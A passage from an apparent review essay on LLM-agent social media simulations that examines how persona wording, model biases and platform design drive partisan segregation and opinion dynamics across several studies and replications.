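Larooij and Törnberg could answer that they assumed partisan users from the start, since their account of the loop begins with reposting that is already emotional and partisan. On that reading, they claim that even a very simple platform will sort users into camps if those users repost along party lines. The simulation supports this useful claim. But the strength of partisan reposting is then an input to the model, and the persona text largely sets it. When they call the segregation spontaneous, they attribute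 to the platform something the agents may have brought with them.

The problem extends to the interventions. Larooij and Törnberg treat their results as upper bounds because they made each change more extreme than a real company would accept. This assumes that agents respond to a change about as much as people would. A bridging feed has little room to change the behaviour of an agent whose prompt describes it as hating Democrats. A person who mildly prefers Republicans might respond much more, in which case the study would underestimate what bridging can do.

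### Unequal attention is a different matter

Persona text explains the concentration of followers much less readily. "You hate Democrats" rules out half the accounts on the platform, but gives an agent no reason to follow the same few Republicans as everyone else. If all agents followed random members of their own party, the E-I index would be −1 and the Gini coefficient would stay near the level expected by chance.

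The platform, on the other hand, has obvious ways to concentrate attention. Popular posts appear in more feeds and so collect more reposts, and agents see an author's follower count just before they decide whether to follow, so an early lead tends to grow. The chronological feed removes the extra exposure for popular posts, and inequality fell when it was used. Larooij and Törnberg did vary the suspected cause here, so the result supports their architectural explanation.

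Reposts could also concentrate on a few posts because one language model makes the choices of all 500 agents. The model may tend to choose the same sort of post whichever persona it is given. Real users' tastes differ more, so they would spread their attention more widely.

The small advantage of strong partisans is more like the party split. The partisanship score comes from thermometer ratings of the two parties, and ratings of this kind also produce the "love" and "hate" lines in the personas. Agents with the highest scores therefore tend to have the most heated personas, and probably write the most heated comments. When Michailidis and colleagues removed partisan statements from the personas, the link between partisanship and reposts weakened.

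### Replications, caveats and press reports

The split is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Larooij and Törnberg found similar patterns with language models other than GPT-4o mini, and Michailidis and colleagues have since run the platform with GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2. With full personas and GPT-4o mini, they found almost no cross-party ties, even though their feed boosted posts from the other party. The split could still be an artefact of the personas, because a model that follows its prompt more faithfully would also reproduce such an artefact more faithfully.

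Larooij and Törnberg describe the agents as black boxes that may carry social biases, warn that generative simulations are even harder to calibrate against real data than older agent-based models, and offer the findings as a starting point for research. A single run took several hours, which limited the number of variations they could try. In April 2025, four months before the platform study appeared, they submitted a critical review of the whole method to a journal, which published it that November as *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025). Törnberg also co-authored the later work that removes partisan statements from the personas. In October 2026, that work still cited the platform study as a preprint.

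Little of this caution reached the headlines. Richter (2025) covered the study in *Science* under the headline *Don't blame the algorithms for online polarization*, with a summary line saying that echo chambers and extreme voices "always emerged" in the tests. "Always" is fair for the feeds and displays the researchers tried. But the headline goes further than the evidence, because a simulation that splits without algorithms cannot show that algorithms contribute nothing to the split among real users. Tangermann concluded in Futurism's *Toxicity of Our City* that platforms "may be doomed" to remain polarised echo chambers. Liberatore was more reserved in *The curious social network experiment populated entirely by chatbots*, published in the Italian daily Il Sole 24 Ore, and noted that the study was still under review.

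Gizmodo's *Researchers Made a Social Media Platform Where Every User Was AI* came closest to identifying the problem when it reported that the bots sorted themselves by their "pre-assigned affiliations" even without an algorithm. Those affiliations are the confound, but the article opens with the general claim that social platforms worsen polarisation without creating it. Bots that are given their affiliations in advance are poor evidence for where people's polarisation comes from.

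### A later model without personas

Nine days after the platform study, Törnberg posted a second paper with a similar message, *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025). In May 2026, PLOS ONE published what appears to be its final version, *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026). That version uses no language model and no personas, so it might seem to supply the missing test.

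The model adapts Thomas Schelling's account of residential segregation, in which people with mild preferences about their neighbours end up in sharply divided neighbourhoods. Törnberg spreads 2,000 agents at random over 20 online communities and randomly gives each agent one of two fixed opinions. On its turn, an agent meets ten random members of its community. If the share who agree with it is no higher than a threshold θ, it moves to another community without knowing who is there.

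When θ is close to 0, the communities stay mixed. They tip at around 0.1, and at 0.2 they separate completely within a few rounds. The tipping point is so low because an agent's chance of leaving rises sharply when θ reaches 0.1. In an evenly mixed community, the chance that none of ten people agrees with an agent is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Once θ reaches 0.1, an agent also leaves when only one of the ten agrees, which raises the chance of leaving to 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. If the community stayed mixed for all 50 rounds, this would raise an agent's chance of ever leaving from 5% to 42%. Each departure also shrinks the remaining minority slightly, which makes its members more likely to leave.

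Törnberg then added an algorithm that matched each agent with agents who shared its opinion for some of its encounters. Segregation fell, because fewer agents were isolated enough to leave. To check the assumption about leaving, he analysed comments on r/MensRights, a Reddit forum that grew more uniform over the years. Users whose language was one standard deviation further from the forum's monthly average had about 17% higher odds of leaving within six months. He presents this only as an illustration, since unusual language may reflect a different topic or style as easily as disagreement.

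The result shows that communities can separate without agents seeking out similar others. It doesn't carry over to the 2025 platform, where agents have no communities to leave and cannot unfollow an account. That platform is a follower network, and Törnberg writes that segregation in such networks typically develops because agents choose similar others. His communities, he adds, separate under conditions in which follower networks would stay relatively mixed. By his reasoning, the 2025 platform's near-complete split requires agents who prefer their own side, and they get that preference from their personas and from how the model responds to those personas.

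The PLOS ONE paper also varies how the agents are disposed towards people who disagree with them, which the platform study holds fixed. The communities go from mixed to fully separated when θ rises from 0 to 0.2, with the architecture unchanged. The nearest equivalent of θ on the 2025 platform is the wording of the personas.

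## Removing partisan statements from the same platform's personas

Larooij and Törnberg changed the platform but not the personas. In October 2026, Michailidis and colleagues kept the same platform, deleted partisan statements from the personas and counted the cross-party ties again. There were almost none with full personas. After they removed three kinds of statement, the share of cross-party ties came close to that of real follow networks, which none of Larooij and Törnberg's six changes had achieved.

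Michailidis and Santos (2026) had already reported the main result in a short workshop paper, *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, using only GPT-4o mini. The October version adds three more models, a questionnaire that agents answer before they interact, and a test with a non-political statement.

### Three layers of partisan text

Persona ablation means removing chosen statements from a persona while keeping the rest of the simulation fixed. For example, the persona of the invented respondent from Ohio includes "You hate Democrats and Joe Biden", "You are a strong Republican" and "You voted for Donald Trump in 2020". The first ablation deletes the love and hate lists. The second also deletes her party identification, and the third deletes her vote as well.

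The remaining text describes a married 52-year-old Protestant who considers herself slightly conservative, worries about the economy and likes church suppers. Michailidis and colleagues deliberately kept ideology and issues, because removing all political content would have reduced polarisation trivially.

The deletions had two phases. The first removed the partisan statements only from each agent's public biography, so other agents saw a less partisan profile while the agent's own prompt stayed the same. The second also removed them from the persona.

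Each setting had ten runs with different random seeds. The runs had 500 agents and 5,000 steps, except those with GPT-5.4 mini, which had 200 agents and 2,000 steps because the model was expensive. In both cases an agent got about ten turns, half as many as in Larooij and Törnberg's runs. The researchers tried one feed that showed the ten newest posts and another that combined five posts from followed accounts with five chosen to favour the opposing party. Their main results come from GPT-4o mini with the second feed, and they report consistent results for the other models and the other feed.

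### Answers before any interaction

Before each simulation, the agents answered a questionnaire about the two parties. Each question went to the model in a separate call that included the persona but no posts or earlier answers. The answers therefore serve as a baseline without interaction, though they describe imagined people.

Agents first rated both parties on the feeling thermometer. They then judged whether members of each party were intelligent, honest, generous, hypocritical, selfish or mean, and could answer "don't know". Finally, they said whether they would follow a member of their own party, a member of the other party, and people who loved or hated each party's leader. For each part, the researchers subtracted the result for the other party from the result for the agent's own party.

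| Statements removed | Warmth gap | Trait and follow gaps | Cross-party ties in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points above the survey | At their widest | Almost none |
| Love and hate lists | About equal to the survey | Unchanged | Little change |
| Lists and party identification | Below the survey | Narrower | Largest increase; Republicans near 21.5% |
| Lists, party identification and vote | Further below the survey | Narrower still for follows | Democrats near 21.5% too |

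The thermometer result is the clearest evidence of exaggeration because it compares the agents with the respondents their personas are based on. Converting ratings into statements of love and hate explains only part of the 15-point difference. If a respondent rates one party 90 and the other 10, and her agent, which now loves one and hates the other, answers 100 and 0, the gap grows by 20 points. That is the most that rounding can add, and it adds nothing for respondents who already answered 100 and 0 or whose ratings fell between the two thresholds, so something else must contribute to the average of 15. A line about hating Trump may lower the agent's rating of his whole party, or the agents of lukewarm respondents may answer like ordinary strong partisans.

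If the second of these is happening, the averages could match after the first ablation because lukewarm respondents are simulated as too partisan and fervent ones as not partisan enough, and the two errors cancel out. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the same survey items had that fault. Their average was roughly right, but their spread was about half that of the human answers. A matching average is therefore weak evidence that the shortened personas represent their respondents well.

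The trait answers were more extreme. With full personas, agents attributed every good trait to their own party and every bad trait to the other. All the Democratic agents called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents judged Democrats the same way. Deleting the love and hate lists did not change these answers. The gaps in trait answers and in whom agents would follow narrowed only when the party identification was removed.

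Oddly, "You hate Democrats" has less effect on whether an agent follows Democrats than "You are a strong Republican". One explanation is that the lists are redundant. If the party label alone makes an agent refuse to follow any opponent, deleting the statement of hatred first cannot change anything, and deleting the label first might not have changed anything either. The order of deletions in a cumulative ablation can therefore hide an effect. Michailidis and colleagues conclude that party identification drives the follow answers, but they name the lists and party identification together as the main drivers of the simulated networks.

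After all three deletions, 46.0% of Democratic agents and 22.4% of Republican agents were willing to follow a member of the other party. Both figures were much lower with full personas.

In a 2024 survey experiment by Mosleh and colleagues, 990 Twitter users imagined that a stranger had just followed them and chose whether to follow him back. His biography identified him as a Democrat, a Republican or just a sports fan. Users were about 21 percentage points less likely to follow an opponent than the sports fan, and about 6 points more likely to follow a co-partisan, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. The human follow gap between co-partisans and opponents was therefore about 27 points, or 34 among people who had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC. If the ablated agents would follow everyone in their own party, their gaps would still be 54 points for Democrats and 78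 for Republicans. They may accept fewer co-partisans, which would bring them closer to the human results. But agents with the full personas refuse opponents far more often than the ablated agents do, and are probably well outside the human range.

People who turned Maddocks down because of his politics did not always say so. Among participants who ignored him when he belonged to the other party and who wrote a coherent explanation, 58% mentioned the party difference.

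### The simulated networks

Deleting partisan statements from the biographies had small effects. The E-I index stayed clearly negative, and agents still mostly followed their own side. Deleting the same statements from the personas raised the index substantially. Removing both the lists and the party identification raised it most, and this increase was statistically significant across the ten runs. The repost advantage of strong partisans also shrank.

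The difference between the two phases shows that an agent's private text matters far more than its public profile, but not that agents ignore one another's politics. In the first phase, an agent with a neutral biography still wrote its comments from a full partisan persona. In the second, all agents wrote from toned-down personas, which changed how choosy they were and probably how easily they could recognise an opponent. Some of the new cross-party ties may have formed because neither agent could tell that the other was an opponent.

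Because the questionnaire names the party outright, agents' increased willingness to follow a declared opponent shows that their preferences changed. It is unknown how much the weaker cues in posts contributed.

Michailidis and colleagues describe the network as moving from complete segregation "toward almost full integration", which is hard to reconcile with their own comparison. At the legislators' 21.5%, nearly four in five ties stay within a party, whereas only half would if two equal parties were fully integrated. Unless the two measures treat agents without a party very differently, the ablated network is about as divided as real political Twitter.

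The workshop paper also made stronger claims in other ways. Michailidis and Santos called the ablated platform healthier overall, and took a rise in clustering as a sign that agents formed tight groups more easily without their extreme personas. With more models, the October version finds no significant change in clustering. It also corrects a formula that correlated reposts with a partisanship score running from −1 for strong Democrats to +1 for strong Republicans, which would measure whether Republicans got more reposts. The new formula uses the score's absolute value, so it measures the advantage of strong partisans on both sides.

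Reaching the legislators' figure of 21.5% is a weak test, because a simulation could match it exactly and still surround most of its agents with the wrong mix of Democrats and Republicans. Tonin and colleagues compared pairs of generated friendship networks whose sorting by vote was almost identical, with assortativity coefficients less than 0.02 apart. The same persona could have quite a different mix of Democrats and Republicans among its friends in the two networks, even when both networks passed all five checks for realistic structure. Michailidis and colleagues accept the general point, and present their ablations as a way to measure how sensitive the results are to the personas, not as a search for the correct persona.

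### What agents stated and what they did

Comparing the questionnaire with the simulation gives an estimate of how much the platform adds to the agents' prior preferences. With full personas it adds very little, because agents who reject nearly all opponents before seeing a single post will build a segregated network whether or not reposts and follows reinforce each other. In the earlier notation, Y(full, off) and Y(full, on) are both close to −1, so even a strong feedback loop would be undetectable.

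The ablated agents are more informative, but their stated rates first need converting. The 46.0% is the share of Democratic agents who would follow an opponent, while the simulation yields the share of ties that go to opponents. If an agent meets equal numbers from both parties, follows its own side with probability f_in and the other side with probability f_out, then

share of ties that cross = f_out / (f_in + f_out)

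With f_in at its maximum of 1, the stated answers imply that 32% of Democrats' ties and 18% of Republicans' ties would cross party lines. The overall share would be about 25%, which gives an E-I index of −0.50. A lower f_in would raise all these figures.

The two percentages resemble Halberstam and Knight's 33% and 20% only by coincidence. The gap among real users came mostly from group size, since liberals and conservatives formed similar shares of the cross-party ties expected by chance, 51% and 56%. In a population with equal-sized parties, the agents would form 63% and 37% of the expected ties, so group size would not explain their gap.

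In the simulation, about 21.5% of ties crossed party lines, slightly below the 25% that the agents' stated answers imply. Accounting for the feed makes the shortfall larger, because half of the feed favoured the other party. If that half held only opponents' posts, the stated preferences would make about a third of ties cross-party. The platform therefore appears to separate the agents somewhat more than their answers would.

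Much of that extra separation probably comes from reposting. An agent can follow an author only after choosing that author's post from ten to repost, and the questionnaire has no equivalent step. When Larooij and Törnberg boosted opponents' posts, agents followed the author after 77% of reposts, and about 92% of the resulting ties were within a party. So even if every repost that didn't lead to a follow was of an opponent's post, at least 71% of reposts were of posts from the agent's own side, although the feed favoured opponents. But agents already have this preference on their first turn, so it isn't evidence of feedback between agents.

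Feedback had little time to develop, and a longer run might show more of it. If the ablated agents reposted and followed as often as Larooij and Törnberg's agents, each would have followed about four accounts in its ten turns.

One result suggests that agents' stated preferences can differ from the ties they form in the simulation. On the questionnaire, Republican agents were more reluctant than Democratic agents to follow opponents, yet they reached the 21.5% benchmark first, after the second ablation. Democratic agents reached it only once their personas also omitted their vote. Differences in exposure may explain this. If the sample contained more Democrats, Republican agents would have encountered more opponents than Democratic agents did, and would have followed more of them despite being more selective.

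### Soccer and the salience explanation

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a few lines have so much influence because a persona turns every survey answer into a standing instruction, which makes the subject salient however little the respondent cares about it. On this account, even "You never talk about politics" could backfire by mentioning politics. The workshop paper stated as fact that models treat persona statements as instructions and that this causes the segregation. The October version calls salience one possible explanation, which fits the evidence better.

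As a test, the researchers added "You love soccer" to half the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. Party segregation stayed the same in every ablation condition. Segregation between soccer lovers and haters rose unevenly as the researchers removed more of the political statements, but it soon levelled off and stayed far below party segregation.

The first of these results says less about salience than it seems to. Suppose an agent is r times as likely to follow someone from its own party and s times as likely to follow someone who shares its view of soccer, and that the two preferences multiply. If soccer is spread evenly across the parties, the share of ties within a party is

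(rs + r) / (rs + r + s + 1) = r / (r + 1)

The finding that an extra hobby such as soccer leaves party segregation unchanged shows that adding an unrelated line to the persona is no remedy, which agrees with what Chang and colleagues found when they added invented interests. It does not show that party has made agents disregard the hobby, because soccer drops out of the formula. An agent could care a great deal about soccer and its network would still divide by party exactly as before.

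People behave in much the same way. In *Rooting for the same team*, Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna (2023) ran a field experiment on Twitter during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They created fictional accounts that supported Lula, Bolsonaro or neither, and a particular football club or none. The accounts followed about 4,600 politically active users, and the table gives the share who followed back.

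| Club of the fictional account | Opposing candidate | No candidate shown | Same candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival club | 16.0% | 22.9% | 32.4% |
| Same club | 20.3% | 36.3% | 40.8% |

Sharing a candidate doubled the rate whether or not the clubs matched, so football did not reduce political sorting among real users either. Sharing a club raised the rate by 13 points when the account showed no politics, by about 8 when the account and the user agreed politically, and by only 4 when they disagreed. Politics can therefore overshadow football even without a language model, and club loyalty in Brazil is surely a stronger bond than a liking for soccer.

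The rise in soccer segregation is better evidence for salience, because independent preferences of the kind in the formula would not produce it. Removing some statements does seem to increase the influence of others. But the public biography is short, so removing the political lines also leaves more room to mention soccer, and agents may have sorted by soccer more because they could see it more often. Ajzenman and colleagues changed what users saw about a stranger, whereas the soccer test changed an agent's own persona and possibly its visible biography too.

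The low ceiling on soccer segregation is hard to reconcile with the salience account. "You hate soccer" has the same form as "You hate Democrats", so if a model treated every line as an equally strong instruction, the two should divide the network to about the same degree. Michailidis and colleagues write that persona statements have equal weight, but also that political identity gets disproportionate weight in behaviour. More likely, the survey-to-prompt conversion treats all lines equally, and the model then gives some of them far more weight. Its training text contains much more about how partisans treat each other than about feuds between people who like soccer and people who don't. The platform may also contribute, since agents share and comment on news, which offers more occasions for partisanship than for sport.

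### Party as a real cause of ties

A serious objection to treating these results as proof of an artefact is that party affects who real people form ties with, so removing it should reduce segregation even in a perfectly valid model. Similarly, deleting age from a good simulation of school friendships would stop pupils sorting by age, but this wouldn't show that the sorting was an artefact of the simulation.

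The premise is well supported, including by Mosleh and colleagues' 2021 field experiment. Removing the partisan statements should reduce segregation in both a faithful model and a caricature, so the reduction alone cannot distinguish them.

The level of segregation suggests that the full personas exaggerated partisan sorting. If they were faithful, their networks should have been about as segregated as human ones before the party statements were removed. But almost no ties crossed party lines, compared with 21.5% among state legislators, who are partisans by profession. Gopal and colleagues counted retweets instead, as the platform's rules arguably require, and still found that 9.5% crossed. Removing the party statements brought the agents' networks to about the human level, whereas removing a real cause from a faithful model should have made them much less segregated than human ones. Ideology,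 issues and demographics were evidently enough to sort the agents about as strongly as real political users, and the explicit party statements increased the sorting further. This argument is limited because "slightly conservative" is a strong hint of party, and the ablation never removed it.

Michailidis and colleagues' results offer three further replies of unequal strength. First, full personas overshoot the respondents' own thermometer ratings by 15 points, which is direct proof of exaggeration that the objection cannot be used to dismiss. But deleting the love and hate lists removed the overshoot and barely changed the follow answers or the network. The exaggeration that the survey can confirm is therefore largely separate from whatever keeps the parties apart.

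The near-unanimous trait judgements are more informative, because they changed together with the follow answers. The ANES has no matching questions, so they can't be compared with human answers. Still, the personas come from a national sample that includes mild partisans, and the agents could answer "don't know". It is hard to believe that every Democrat in such a sample would call Republicans selfish and mean. A real effect of party should be stronger in some people than in others, but the effect was the same across these agents.

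The last reply to the objection is that no set of deletions matched every benchmark. Once deletions had led Democratic agents to follow enough Republicans to match the benchmark, the agents' warmth gap was smaller than the survey's. This is a good reason not to treat any of the shortened personas as correct, but it does little to answer the objection, because a valid model would also miss benchmarks if one of its real causes were removed.

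Together, the replies show that full personas exaggerate partisanship, and that their wording determines whether the network is almost completely divided or about as divided as Twitter. The replies don't show how much of the change comes from removing a distortion and how much from removing real partisanship. Separating the two would require a persona that states the party but discriminates between parties only about as much as people do.

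### Stereotypes that survive the deletions

Deleting partisan statements works well for testing the effect of written instructions such as "You hate Democrats", but less well for testing the effect of stereotypes. Removing "You are a strong Republican" removes both the stated fact and everything the model inferred from it, so their effects cannot be separated. The model can also still draw inferences from the remaining details. For example, it could easily infer that a slightly conservative Protestant from Ohio who likes country music and church suppers is a Republican.

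The order of the results suggests that stereotypes contributed to the hostility. The lists are the most explicit instructions to dislike the other side, but removing them first made almost no difference to whom agents would follow. The change came when the party label was deleted, even though the label contains no instruction about other people. As before, redundancy between the lists and the label could explain this. If it doesn't, much of the hostility came from the model's stereotype of a strong Republican.

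The difference between the parties is further evidence that the remaining persona text affects whom agents follow. With full personas, Democratic and Republican agents preferred their own side equally. As the partisan statements were removed, Republican agents became less willing than Democratic agents to follow opponents, and the gap widened with each deletion until Democratic agents were twice as willing. Neither field experiment by Mosleh and colleagues found a significant difference of this kind among people, although neither was precise enough to exclude a moderate one. The gap appeared only after statements were deleted, so it must come from the remaining text. Conservative respondents in the sample may have held stronger views, or the model may associate "conservative" with more hostility than "liberal". Michailidis and colleagues connect the gap with earlier evidence that models caricature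 right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

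## Simulations in which agents can change their opinions

On the survey-based platforms, agents can change whom they follow but not their opinions, because every prompt repeats the same persona. In other simulations, agents report their opinions again after each exchange, which can show whether opinions move apart. In the earliest of these simulations, opinions converged towards a position that the language model itself favoured.

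### Convergence on the model's own view

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ten GPT-3.5 agents discuss claims known to be true or false, such as the claim that the Earth is flat. Each persona gave a name, age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation and political leaning, along with an opinion of the claim from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). Two agents started at each of the five values. Starting opinions were largely unrelated to party. For example, of the two agents who began at −2, one was a strong Republican and the other a strong Democrat.

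In each of 100 steps, the program picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet, and the other read it and reported its "honest belief", which a second language model converted into a number. In the prompt, the researchers told agents they could change or keep their belief. The researchers covered 15 topics, each in a false version and a true one. They repeated the runs with instructions to show weak or strong confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's views and discount the rest.

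| Confirmation-bias instruction | Mean, false claims | Spread, false claims | Mean, true claims | Spread, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting opinions) | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| None | −1.33 | 0.60 | +0.52 | 0.66 |
| Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 | +0.56 | 0.95 |
| Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the ten opinions, averaged over topics. (Chuang and colleagues report a starting value of 1.49, calculated with the sample formula, but their final values fit the population formula.) Without a bias instruction, the agents mostly rejected the false claims and leaned towards the true ones, and their initial disagreement fell by more than half. On global warming, it disappeared. When the agents were given the true version of the claim, all ten ended at +2, including the strong Republican who had started at −2.

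Two further tests show that the agents didn't need to persuade one another to drift towards the truth. In the first, agents with the same personas each gave ten answers without reading anyone else's tweets, and their answers still drifted that way. In the second, all ten agents began by strongly believing that global warming is a hoax. Their average opinion fell from +2 to −1.3, even though no agent started out on the other side. The drift was weaker when all ten began by strongly rejecting the true version of the claim, with the average rising only from −2 to −1.2. Chuang and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to refute falsehoods more than to endorse truths.

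The same drift occurs in party politics, where often no answer is simply correct. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) staged debates about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They had the model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats from a prompt that set out the agent's position on all four topics, so the two sides began far apart. A third, "default" agent had only the line "You are an American" and stood in for the model's own view. Each prompt contained the agent's life story and the debate so far. Before the debate and after every round, the agents privately rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings over 40 debates for each setting.

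The default agent barely moved. When it leaned towards one side, the opposing partisan gave up much of its position, and when it leaned towards neither, the two partisans met near the middle. Most of the movement came in the first round. The partisans shifted in the same directions without the default agent, so its arguments can't have been the main cause.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also paired Republican agents with each other. These agents became more moderate and moved closer to the model's view, which would not have happened if they merely tended to agree with whoever they were talking to. Like-minded people who talk to each other, by contrast, tend to become more extreme. In a last test, the researchers kept the agents' life stories but changed the model. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 answers that an agent with a partisan persona had given to political questions.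 The agents then moved towards the newly trained view.

The agents rate themselves, and *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) warns that self-assessment can amplify a model's biases. But Chuang and colleagues found a similar drift when a separate model did the rating, so self-assessment is unlikely to explain all of the drift.

### When only the persona keeps agents apart

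A small formula shows why this matters for personas. Suppose an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its current opinion xᵢ, the average opinion x̄ of the agents it hears, the opinion pᵢ that its persona states, and the view m that the model favours:

next xᵢ = a·xᵢ + b·x̄ + c·pᵢ + d·m, where a + b + c + d = 1

Without the last term, this is a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a classic formula in which people listen to others but stay partly attached to their first opinion. If every agent hears every other, opinions settle at

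average opinion = (c·p̄ + d·m) / (c + d)

spread of opinions = c / (b + c + d) × spread of the persona opinions

The average opinion moves from the personas' assigned opinions towards the model's view, and agents continue to disagree only because of c, the weight of the persona text. If the prompt stops stating the assigned opinions after the first step, c is zero and all agents end up with the model's view.

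Averaging alone cannot move opinions outside their starting range, so something else must be influencing a group that leaves it. In a 2023 simulation, the ten agents who believed climate change was a hoax left their starting range. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that agents' support for the correct answer also left the starting range in some newer model families. In other families, each agent's hidden anchor matched its initial opinion, and the group stayed within its starting range.

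In follow networks, persona text can add partisanship that the survey respondents don't have. The confound is reversed when agents can change their opinions, because the model can remove disagreement that people do have, and the persona text may be the only thing that preserves it. A run with reduced personas is therefore not a neutral baseline for opinions. If opinions split with full personas and converge with reduced ones, the difference Y(full, on) − Y(reduced, on) is large, but some of it may come from artificial consensus in the reduced run rather than exaggerated personas in the full run.

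Some researchers build in a large c. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) repeats the prompt that assigns an agent its opinion every time the agent posts, and also shows the agent up to ten posts from its neighbours. The repetition counteracts the model's pull, but any lasting disagreement then partly reflects how well the model follows its prompt.

Confirmation-bias instructions have a similar effect. The strong version used by Chuang and colleagues includes the words "will completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs", so an agent that obeys has little reason to leave its assigned opinion. The last row of the table is consistent with this. The spread stayed close to its starting value of 1.41, ending at 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones. What Chuang and colleagues call fragmentation is mostly disagreement that they assigned at the start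 and the instruction preserved.

There are exceptions in both directions. On the false version of the global-warming claim, agents that kept a running summary of their experience reached a spread of 1.90, close to the maximum of 2, so some agents with mild opinions must have moved to the extremes. With Vicuna-33B, an open model, the spread fell to about 0.72 even under the strong instruction.

Chuang and colleagues varied the instruction much as older agent-based models vary a parameter for confirmation bias, and they also found that stronger bias led to less consensus. That is a legitimate experiment, but it would be a mistake to leave such an instruction in every prompt and then report that the fragmentation arose from the agents' conversations.

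### Polarisation from hearing one's own side

In the formula above, hearing other agents can only reduce disagreement, because everyone hears the same average. Interaction could increase disagreement if agents mostly heard more extreme members of their own side. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024) tested this with 100 agents that had no age, religion, party or other demographic identity.

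Each agent had a name, a stance and a short reason for it. The agents discussed whether AI should have human rights and whether students who finish a master's degree should go on to a doctorate or find a job. Twenty agents started at each of five stances, from −2 to +2. On each of ten turns, an agent read the stances and reasons of five others and was prompted for its own stance and reason after the discussion. The next prompt stated this new stance instead of the original one, so the persona text did not tie the agent to its first opinion.

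A parameter α sets the strength of the echo chamber. For an agent with a positive stance sᵢ, the chance of hearing an agent with stance sⱼ depends on

1 / (1 + e^(−α(sⱼ − sᵢ)))

This favours partners further out on the agent's own side. The rule for negative stances mirrors it, and a neutral agent is more likely to hear another neutral agent than one with any other given stance. If the program draws partners in proportion to these values, an agent at +1 initially hears an average stance of about 0.57 when α is 0.5 and about 1.05 when α is 1. An α of 0.5 therefore pulls mild agents towards the middle, while an α of 1 leaves them where they are or pushes them slightly outwards.

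| Question and model (English) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI rights, GPT-3.5 | All mildly against | 69 mildly against, 31 in favour |
| AI rights, GPT-4 | 99 strongly against | 55 strongly against, 45 strongly in favour |
| Doctorate or job, GPT-3.5 | All for the doctorate | 87 for the doctorate, 11 for a job |
| Doctorate or job, GPT-4 | 50 strongly for a job, 40 strongly for the doctorate | 43 strongly for each |

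On AI rights, GPT-4 agents with the same starting stances and the same prompt ended up nearly unanimous under one setting of α and split into two extreme camps under the other. The settings differed only in how agents' partners were chosen, so this polarisation comes from interaction. Ohagi's main comparisons include no run in which agents hear from nobody, but changing α provides much of the same evidence.

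The result is narrow, partly because the rule for choosing partners favours extreme opinions by design. Even an agent that simply averaged what it heard could become more extreme under this rule. Ohagi also studied whether groups of AI agents might polarise, not whether people do. The model's own bias remained strong, and the AI-rights runs that converged almost always did so against rights. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 agents reached unanimity on both questions even at α = 1. GPT-4 agents did too on the doctorate question, where they all ended up neutral.

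Ohagi then added the same sentence to every agent's persona. With "You are a stubborn person and always think you are right", the stances after ten turns were almost identical to the starting ones. In a regression of each agent's new stance on its old stance and the average stance it had heard from others, the weight on that average fell from 0.53 to 0.01. Telling agents that they were easily swayed raised this weight to 0.90 but barely changed the final distribution of stances. A persona can therefore nearly eliminate the influence of interaction without mentioning the topic or any political group.

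### Opinions about euthanasia, and a reproduction

*Decoding Echo Chambers* (Wang, Liu et al., 2024) used richer personas, though still without a political party. Each of its 50 GPT-4o mini agents had a random gender, an age between 18 and 64, a level of education and a positive or negative version of each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness. Their starting beliefs were spread evenly from −2 to +2. The agents discussed euthanasia for 30 simulated days on a fixed network, and each heard only neighbours whose beliefs were within two points of its own. At the end of each day, each agent summarised what it had heard, added the summary to a long-term memory, reflected and revised its belief.

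Wang and colleagues measured polarisation as the variance of beliefs across the population. It rose by 0.584 in each of the two networks designed to resemble real social networks and by 0.936 in a random one. Agents' beliefs also became more strongly correlated with their neighbours' beliefs in all three networks, although in the random network the differences between neighbours grew as well. If the 50 agents started evenly divided among five values, each one that moved from a mild to a strong position on its own side would add about 0.06 to the variance. Ten such moves, balanced between the sides, would therefore account for the rise of 0.584.

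Those ten agents might have changed their opinions without hearing from any others. The main comparisons are between networks, between the simulation and older mathematical models, and between runs with and without messages meant to reduce polarisation, and none of them removes the personas or the interaction. Agents that reflect on euthanasia every day for a month may harden their views on their own, as the opinions of Chuang and colleagues' agents drifted when they answered alone.

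The personas may also have shaped how opinions moved. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that went from a balanced view to strong rejection in eight days, which they link partly to its impulsive personality and its education. They also report that agents with "credulous" traits changed their beliefs by 1.09 points on average and "skeptical" ones by 0.83. But if the two groups were of similar size, that difference is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that the traits worked as intended.

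In May 2026, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues rebuilt the experiment from interchangeable parts in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*. EASE stands for environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation. They ran each network five times. In the scale-free network, where a few agents have far more ties than the rest, polarisation rose by 0.590, almost exactly the original figure. The correlation between an agent's belief and its neighbours' beliefs rose by 0.579, compared with 0.670 in the original.

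The result for the random network didn't reproduce as well. Its polarisation rose by 0.460, which made it the least polarised of the three networks instead of the most. That is still more than three quarters of the rise in the scale-free network. Wang and colleagues had found no large echo chambers in random networks, so much of the rise in polarisation apparently doesn't depend on them.

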